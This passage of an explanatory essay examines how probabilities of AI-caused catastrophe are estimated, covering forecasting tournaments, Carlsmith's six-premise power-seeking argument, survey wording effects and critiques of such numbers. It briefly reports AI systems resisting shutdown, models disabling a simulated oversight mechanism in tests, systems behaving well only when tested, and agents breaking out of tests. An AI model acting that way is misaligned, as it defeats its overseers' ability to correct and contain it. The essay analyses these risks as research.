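Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but the sceptics did little to cause this. Six of the group's eleven members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had come to think that an AI takeover without extinction was more likely, an outcome not counted under the definition.

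In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for extinction risk rests on theory with few real examples. The concerned group argued that nobody knows how to prevent misalignment in advanced AI, that competition makes developers careless, and that systems with almost any goal would gather resources and resist shutdown.

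When the sceptics described the concerned group's view, they left out one argument, that *survival* requires many things to go right. This mirrors the sceptics' own leading argument, since each side held that the outcome it thought unlikely would need a long chain of events.

### Which short-run questions could divide them

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, short-run questions whose answers should change estimates of the long-run risk. They chose the most promising, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. Each question asked whether some event would happen, and participants estimated its probability and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did happen. The table gives the median estimates for six of these questions. When no such event was assumed, the median probabilities of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

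| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Chance of catastrophe if it happens (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| A panel chosen by the concerned side accepts a theoretical solution to misalignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
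| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

A theoretical solution would nearly end the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' views. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, though even if testers found the abilities in the first row, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to only 1%. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Fast economic growth, often raised in debates about AI, would not change the median person's estimate on either side.

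The question in the first row was the best one for bringing the two sides together, but even that would probably narrow the gap only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate its effect on a sceptic they call Blake, who starts at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who starts at 22.9%. If testers find the abilities, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If they don't, Blake moves to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, which narrows it to about 19. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Using a compromise probability of 22%, the gap should shrink by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

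The figure is so small partly for a mathematical reason. A person's present credence has to equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. And if Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely the testers' finding was, the expected gap between them would have stayed at 22.7 points.

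A crux can close a large gap between two people only if they disagree strongly about the short-run event but would agree about the catastrophe once they knew whether the event had happened. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance, and Bob thinks 44%. Their whole dispute is then about growth and would be settled by 2030. The institute looked for a question like that but did not find one. Its participants did disagree about events before 2030, in some cases by a factor of 25 or more, but they would still disagree widely about the catastrophe after seeing the same events.

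### How much of the disagreement is about the longer run

Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

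Both groups in the study also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: AI causes extinction, misaligned AI halves the human population, or AI brings human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The concerned group gave a median of 40% for at least one of these and the sceptics 30%, whereas their earlier estimates had differed by more than a hundredfold. Much of the dispute thus seems to be about when things go badly, with the concerned group putting most of its probability before 2100 and the sceptics spreading theirs over the millennium.

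That reading needs some caution, because the question changed the outcome as well as the period. It also counts a world of miserable survivors, which the earlier question did not. Another question shows the effect of the outcome alone. It asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics' median was 1%, against 32% for the other group. The sceptics thought mass death was about ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe, which fits their view that the last survivors are very hard to kill. But the groups still differed by a factor of 32, so most of their dispute about this century is not about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

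Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the rest of the disagreement to differences of outlook that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps.

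One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* thought it should count heavily against those arguments that they failed to persuade people chosen for good judgement. The reader reasoned that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the superforecasters had little to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That seems a fair reason to doubt the highest estimates, but it is weaker support for a figure as low as 0.1%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that typically stay open for months, and the sceptics themselves stressed how unreliable forecasts for 2100 are. They also didn't think their low numbers made the problem unimportant, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

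### The 2026 panel

In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. At its launch the panel had over 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about major risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same threshold for a catastrophe as in 2022, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but asked for separate forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe:

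| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Experts who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share thought the other dangers were substantial even without AI.

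These forecasts are conditional, like Marcus Williams's 70%, which assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. They show that the experts think the speed of progress over a few years matters a lot for the rest of the century, but the overall probability also depends on how likely each scenario is. If someone gives the slow scenario 30% and the rapid one 25%, and thinks the risk by 2100 is 4% if progress is somewhere in between, their overall figure is 0.30 × 2% + 0.45 × 4% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4.9%. If they instead gave rapid progress 50% and the other two scenarios 25% each, it would be 6.5%.

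The table also doesn't show that deliberately slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world with rapid progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways. For instance, its governments may be racing each other, which could be dangerous in itself. If progress were slow because it turned out to be technically hard, the lower risk in that world would be weak evidence of what a treaty would achieve. The experts' written explanations do support some direct effect, since both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But we can't tell from the medians how much of the fivefold difference comes from that effect.

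Wave 9 also covered nearer-term harms. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040.

The experts and superforecasters gave the same median forecast, a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

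### Agreement on the smaller event

The two groups were also close on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic here, with a median forecast of 70% compared with the experts' 62%. If such an event happens, both groups gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. For the median expert, that works out to an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

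The forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Most of these are accidents or misuse, so a forecaster can give the event a 70% probability without expecting any AI system to turn against its creators.

It is less clear whether the two groups still disagree about the larger catastrophe, because the institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for it. Their agreement on the smaller event is weak evidence that they have converged on the larger one. In 2022 they were already fairly close on short-run questions but differed more than fivefold on catastrophe. The sceptics' main argument was always that a deadly accident would still be far short of killing a large part of humanity, so someone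 can think such an accident likely and still think it very unlikely to escalate that far.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. An overall expert figure between 2% and 10% would be below the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022, and closer to the superforecasters' 2.13%. But the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, whereas the 12% came from 32 AI specialists in a tournament that drew heavily on people already worried about existential risk. The gap could have narrowed simply because the institute asked different experts.

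## How is a probability built up from an argument?

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an event that has no record of frequencies by splitting the path to it into steps. The forecaster judges how likely each step is if all the earlier steps have happened, then multiplies these probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six steps and estimated a probability of about 5% that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10%.

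The multiplication follows from a rule of probability, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Suppose a traveller has a 20% chance of missing her train and, if she misses it, a 90% chance of missing a meeting. The chance that she misses both is 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%. The 90% has to be the chance *given* the missed train. If she misses 22% of her meetings overall, using that number instead gives 4.4%, about a quarter of the correct figure. Some critics think people make the same mistake when they estimate the risk from AI.

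### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was concerned with what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, make plans and carry them out, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do.

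| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
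| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers with a different forecast to substitute theirs. On incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many of the tasks people want done. He left 20% mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do those tasks well enough.

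He found the difficulty premise much harder to judge. Because developers don't directly control what a system aims at, he expected a fully safe APS system to be very difficult to build. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Companies also have good reasons not to release a system that looks dangerous, though they might still release it if it hid its aims, was very profitable, or a competitor was about to release one.

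If that premise holds, unsafe systems exist that people are tempted to use, and Carlsmith thought it fairly likely that the less responsible people would use them. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. His main doubt was that smaller accidents would probably come first and people might respond to them. Disempowering everyone would go far beyond that level of harm, which is why he put that premise at 40%, though he thought a world that had already let things get so far would be in a dire position. He had not thought much about the last premise, which would be true almost automatically under the definition in AI Impacts' surveys.

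### Re-rating the premises in 2026

Carlsmith's note about the increase to more than 10% gives no new numbers for the premises. Feasibility and incentives can't account for all of it, because even if both were certain the product would be only 9.9%. (He had said he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one caused by a system that someone released unintentionally. That would be enough to pass 10%.)

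Later developments have also affected those two premises the most. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2024 expected very capable AI much sooner than those surveyed in 2022. As for incentives, developers now sell systems that plan and carry out tasks on a computer, so planning looks much less likely to be of little use. A reader in 2026 might reasonably put feasibility at 90% and incentives at 95%. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the product is 8.4%.

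The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism suggest that unwanted aims are hard to train away. But testers caught the models, and Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance. A lot depends on whether systems can tell a test from real use, because a system that can could behave well in tests and misbehave afterward. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, lists this kind of awareness as a precondition of the risk. Raising the difficulty premise from 40% to 50% would increase the 8.4% to 10.6%, and lowering the premise to 30% would reduce the 8.4% to 6.3%.

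Events have hardly tested the later premises. The AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 caused nowhere near a trillion dollars of damage. Those breakouts were the sort of small accident that Carlsmith expected to come first, and whether they should raise or lower his 65% estimate depends on how well companies and governments respond.

### How sensitive the product is

A proportional change in one factor changes the product by the same proportion. Ten percentage points therefore matter more for a premise that starts at 40% than for one that starts at 80%. Starting from Carlsmith's original numbers and changing one at a time:

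| Premise | Carlsmith | Product if 10 points lower | Product if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

No single change matters much, but raising Carlsmith's probability for every premise except the last by ten percentage points gives a product of 12.0%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. So two people who disagree fairly mildly about each premise could reach estimates that differ by almost a factor of seven. Carlsmith's low and high values gave him a range of about 1% to 40%. He also noticed that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

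### Do long chains make everything look improbable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps tends to produce too low an estimate, an error he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". One cause is that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% ends up at 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty, even if every step is practically certain. An author can therefore make almost any conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument into enough steps.

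The other cause is the traveller's mistake. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI competently. If it does, a dangerous release has a 10% probability, and so does a failure to contain the system afterwards. If it doesn't, each has a 90% probability. Judged separately, each has a 50% probability, and multiplying them gives 25%. The correct probability of both is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 81%, or 41%, because a dangerous release is strong evidence that the world is handling AI incompetently. To rate Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, a reader has to imagine a world that has already failed to heed its warnings and suffered a trillion dollars of damage, which few people can do vividly enough.

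Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument has only three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, again giving about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares put them at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%, and he thought even this was a bit low because of the multiple stage fallacy. Both men rated the same three premises, so the gap comes from their views about AI rather than from the number of steps. Soares thinks that a system could overpower humanity mostly by thinking, for instance by designing molecular machines and hiring people over the internet to do the physical work, and that such abilities don't grow smoothly. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually start out poor and improve gradually, as aeroplanes did.

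Soares later modelled the risk differently. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's catastrophe as needing all six conditions, whereas any one of several is enough in Soares's model. In a model like Soares's, the reluctance to give extreme probabilities pushes estimates up. If survival needs five things to go right and someone gives each of them 80%, the chance of catastrophe is 67%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne organise the question by ways in which humanity might survive. In their "alignment survival story", AI becomes extremely powerful but people succeed in aligning it with human values, which the three doubt will happen. Catastrophe requires every such story to fail, so its probability is again a product, this time of the stories' chances of failure.

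Carlsmith responded to the fallacy by arguing that a short argument can hide steps just as a long one can exaggerate them, and that some events do depend on many things. He also restated his premises as reasons why things would go well and got the same result, but he admitted that by then he was used to his own numbers.

A better check is to ask the same people for both the steps and the total. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters rate Carlsmith's premises. They put the probability that all six are true at 1%, but their median answers for the separate premises multiply to only 0.2%. Some of that gap may arise because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk. Asked directly about catastrophe from out-of-control AI, they gave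 23.2% on average, while their averages for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Multiplying the steps therefore seems to bias the estimate downward, by a fifth in Bates's survey and perhaps by a factor of five in Good Judgment's. Correcting for even the larger bias would raise Carlsmith's 5% only to about 25%, far short of Soares's 77%.

### Are the steps granted too easily?

Other critics think Carlsmith's numbers are too high. His argument assumes that AI systems with many different goals would have reason to seek power, which some researchers have tried to prove mathematically. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to such proofs and applies them to two, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Carlsmith's estimate does not rest on the proofs, since he tried to avoid treating AI systems as maximisers of a mathematical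 function, so the challenges are a less serious problem for it. His 40% for the difficulty premise also leaves a lot of room for the power-seeking idea to be wrong.

The superforecasters' answers challenge Carlsmith's estimate more directly. They gave higher probabilities than he did to feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and difficulty (58%), but only 25% to a trillion dollars of damage, 5% to disempowerment, and 40% to disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. So they thought people would be tempted to build dangerous systems but would stop those systems in time. Carlsmith wrote that their arguments had not moved him much, though their low total had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He saw less reason to defer to them on the last premise, which he considered largely a question of ethics.

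He had already raised two such doubts himself. The whole story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and such stories about the future are usually wrong. He also discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who were worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, but no one can check whether he allowed enough.

### Putting a distribution on each step

Carlsmith used one number for each premise even though he was very unsure of all of them. Bates tried to account for that uncertainty. The 42 respondents rated steps much like Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline and assuming that someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. An extra step excluded cases in which people deliberately gave the AI a catastrophic task.

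Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply these answers, and repeat the process 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

Low results are common because a single low answer sharply lowers the product. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it up to 1.3%. Because no answer can exceed 100%, the others can't fully make up for a very low one.

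This explains the lopsided spread of the results, but not the 1.6%, which is the *geometric mean of odds*. The ordinary mean of Bates's results was about 9.6%. Spreading out each factor around the same mean doesn't lower the ordinary mean if the random picks for different steps are independent, because the mean of the products then equals the product of the means.

Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1% risk of catastrophe or in one with a 50% risk. The chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary mean of the two risks, 25.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a lower figure. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so the odds here are 1/99 and 1. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.10, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The geometric mean has some merit for combining several forecasters' opinions about one event,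 and Bates only weakly preferred it.

The headline also depends on mixing different people's answers. Imagine an optimist who gives 10% to each of three steps and a pessimist who gives 90%. Their own totals are 0.1% and 73%, which average 36.5%. If a computer picks between them at random for each step, the average is only 12.5%. That would be right if their views on each step were unrelated. But someone who thinks AI is hard to align may, for the same reasons, think it is hard to contain, and Bates acknowledged that the method breaks down if the steps are correlated. When a reader pressed the point, Bates also calculated the results with each person's answers kept together:

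| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers picked at random from different people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The 18.7% from multiplying the survey averages is higher still, because those averages were geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers near 100%. The pooling method can therefore change the estimate more than tenfold even when the answers are the same.

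Bates didn't want readers to rely on any single average, and thought it more important to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. Disempowerment was one of the most informative steps for telling the two apart. Carlsmith gave it a probability of 40% and the superforecasters 5%, while Bates's respondents gave it 57% on average, and those who considered themselves experts gave it 76%. Better evidence about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system would do more to settle the dispute than better forecasts of when such systems will arrive.

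### Starting from past cases

A forecaster can also start from a *reference class*, a group of past cases that resemble the new one, and use how often the outcome occurred in that group. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for AI more capable than people. These are some of the fifty-year figures that bear on human extinction:

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted mean |
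|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable species arrives | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products such as cars and drugs | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Present AI systems | Chance that one kills everybody | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

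The highest mean is more than a thousand times the lowest, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class. It also depends on what is counted within the class. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the raw frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction that adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. With n harmless inventions, the estimate is then 0.5/(n + 1), or 4.5% for ten inventions and 0.6% for eighty. Counting only nuclear weapons and a few other inventions as threatening therefore gives a much higher risk than counting every technology that ever alarmed people.

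*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses two other classes: events that killed a large share of the world's population, and extinctions of species. It finds 11 events that killed 1% of the population within a decade. Humanity survived all of them, so a reader who starts from this class will think human extinction very unlikely. Starting from extinct species would make the reader much less confident of that.

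To choose between the classes, a forecaster has to decide what AI is like, which raises the same questions as Carlsmith's premises. AI resembles earlier inventions if people keep control of what it does, and it resembles a rival species if it pursues its own aims. Carlsmith found the comparison with species suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

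Reference classes can still serve as a rough check on a chain of steps. Freitas-Groff averaged across his classes in several ways and got 0.03% to 4% for the probability of human extinction by 2070, and 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control. He reasoned that the existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie somewhere between the two. Carlsmith's 5% and his later figure of more than 10% both fit, but so would almost any estimate between 1% and 20%.

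## How far can these numbers be trusted?

Surveys, forecasting tournaments and arguments built on chains of premises have produced probabilities of an AI catastrophe that range from far below 1% to above 70%. These numbers are fairly good evidence of how worried different groups are, but much weaker evidence of the size of the risk. Changing the wording of a question or the choice of respondents can shift the median several-fold. In one experiment, a different answer format lowered the public's estimate by a factor of about 600,000.

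### Three ways to justify a probability

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case against relying on such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on forecasts of AI risk, but not to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions. They argue that a government that forbids something, such as the open release of AI models, owes a reason to the people who lose out, and that a forecast of 10% counts as a reason only if the forecasters can justify it.

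Forecasters can support a probability by *induction* from a reference class. For AI, they have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's averages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

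*Deduction* starts from a theory instead. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control it. Carlsmith deduces his overall probability by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, but each of those is a judgement.

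The remaining way to estimate these risks is by judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. In their written explanations, the forecasters mostly speculated as anyone might, without using quantitative models.

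### Would a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is almost no evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities, so it can't make up for being unable to explain such an estimate. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and so does G, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Because G's forecasts are wrong on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point, it would take about a hundred million questions to show that F is better.

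That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If F and G answer the same questions, luck affects both scores alike, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough, because G's forecasts then imply ten occurrences and only about five happen. Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 500 events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if the 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be under 1%.

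So if organisers asked hundreds of questions about rare events, they could catch forecasters who exaggerate how likely such events are. They still couldn't show that skill at forecasting floods and coups carries over to AI. The objection about track records is therefore mostly the same as the objection that there is no reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both points seem fair, but their third is weaker. They argue that a forecaster torn between several values would do best near the top of the range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens. But, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the score rewards reporting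 the *mean* of those values. Someone equally torn between 0.01% and 2% should report about 1%, which is their credence and not an exaggeration of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. One reader of their essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

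### A reply from Metaculus

An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, published a reply in a personal capacity. The employee first points out that people who refuse to give numbers use words like "negligible" instead, which different readers interpret very differently. But readers interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism, which baffled experts.

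The reply illustrates the value of numbers with a person who puts the AI risk at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-aided cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. This mistake is a stronger argument for numbers than the one the example was meant to make, because nobody could have caught it if the person had just said "very unlikely".

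The employee next argues that forecasters can say useful things about events without a clear reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The result is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting works in geopolitics. Unlike people forecasting extinction by 2100, the Ukraine forecasters had week-to-week evidence from troop movements and soon learned whether they were right.

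A stronger point is that people who reject the numbers still rely on guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", and the employee asks which range. Katja Grace similarly argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey method that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is betting on some view of its harms, whether or not anyone writes the view down. This answers the suggestion that governments could do without such guesses, but not the complaint that attaching a percentage to a guess gives it undeserved authority.

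### Wording and answer format

In AI Impacts' surveys, different wordings of nearly the same question moved the mean by several percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in 2023, as the blogger titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

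| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

titotal attributes the drop to *anchoring*, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen. The lightning example may have pulled answers down, but the percentage format may equally have pulled them up, since the percentages people use in daily life nearly always lie between 1 and 100. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. At least one set of answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

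The median for AI stayed at about half the median for all causes together (40% in the first format and 50% in the second). The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea of how large any of them is.

titotal describes another habit that pushes small probabilities up. A man who knows little about volcanoes is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Not knowing much about an event is no reason to give it at least a 5% chance.

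AI Impacts thinks AI researchers did not make the same mistake. Someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be rounded from a tiny number, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This makes it unlikely that researchers meant something much smaller than they wrote. But the graduates presumably meant their 2% too, and their answers changed when the institute asked them differently. Putting the "1 in X" question to a random half of the researchers in the next survey would be an easy way to find out whether their answers also depend on the wording.

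### Who chooses to answer

Critics have also accused AI Impacts of asking alarmist questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from backers of effective altruism.

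Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question on "extremely bad" outcomes, but not to the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. In 2023 that question had the lowest mean of the four, so if the assumption biased answers upward, something else outweighed the bias. Van Erven's complaint holds for most of the wordings, though one specifies loss of control as the mechanism.

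AI Impacts gives a detailed reply to the charge that worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, since concern about AI risk is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. But the same finding raises a different doubt, because it means that many of the "expert" answers came from people who had given the question little thought.

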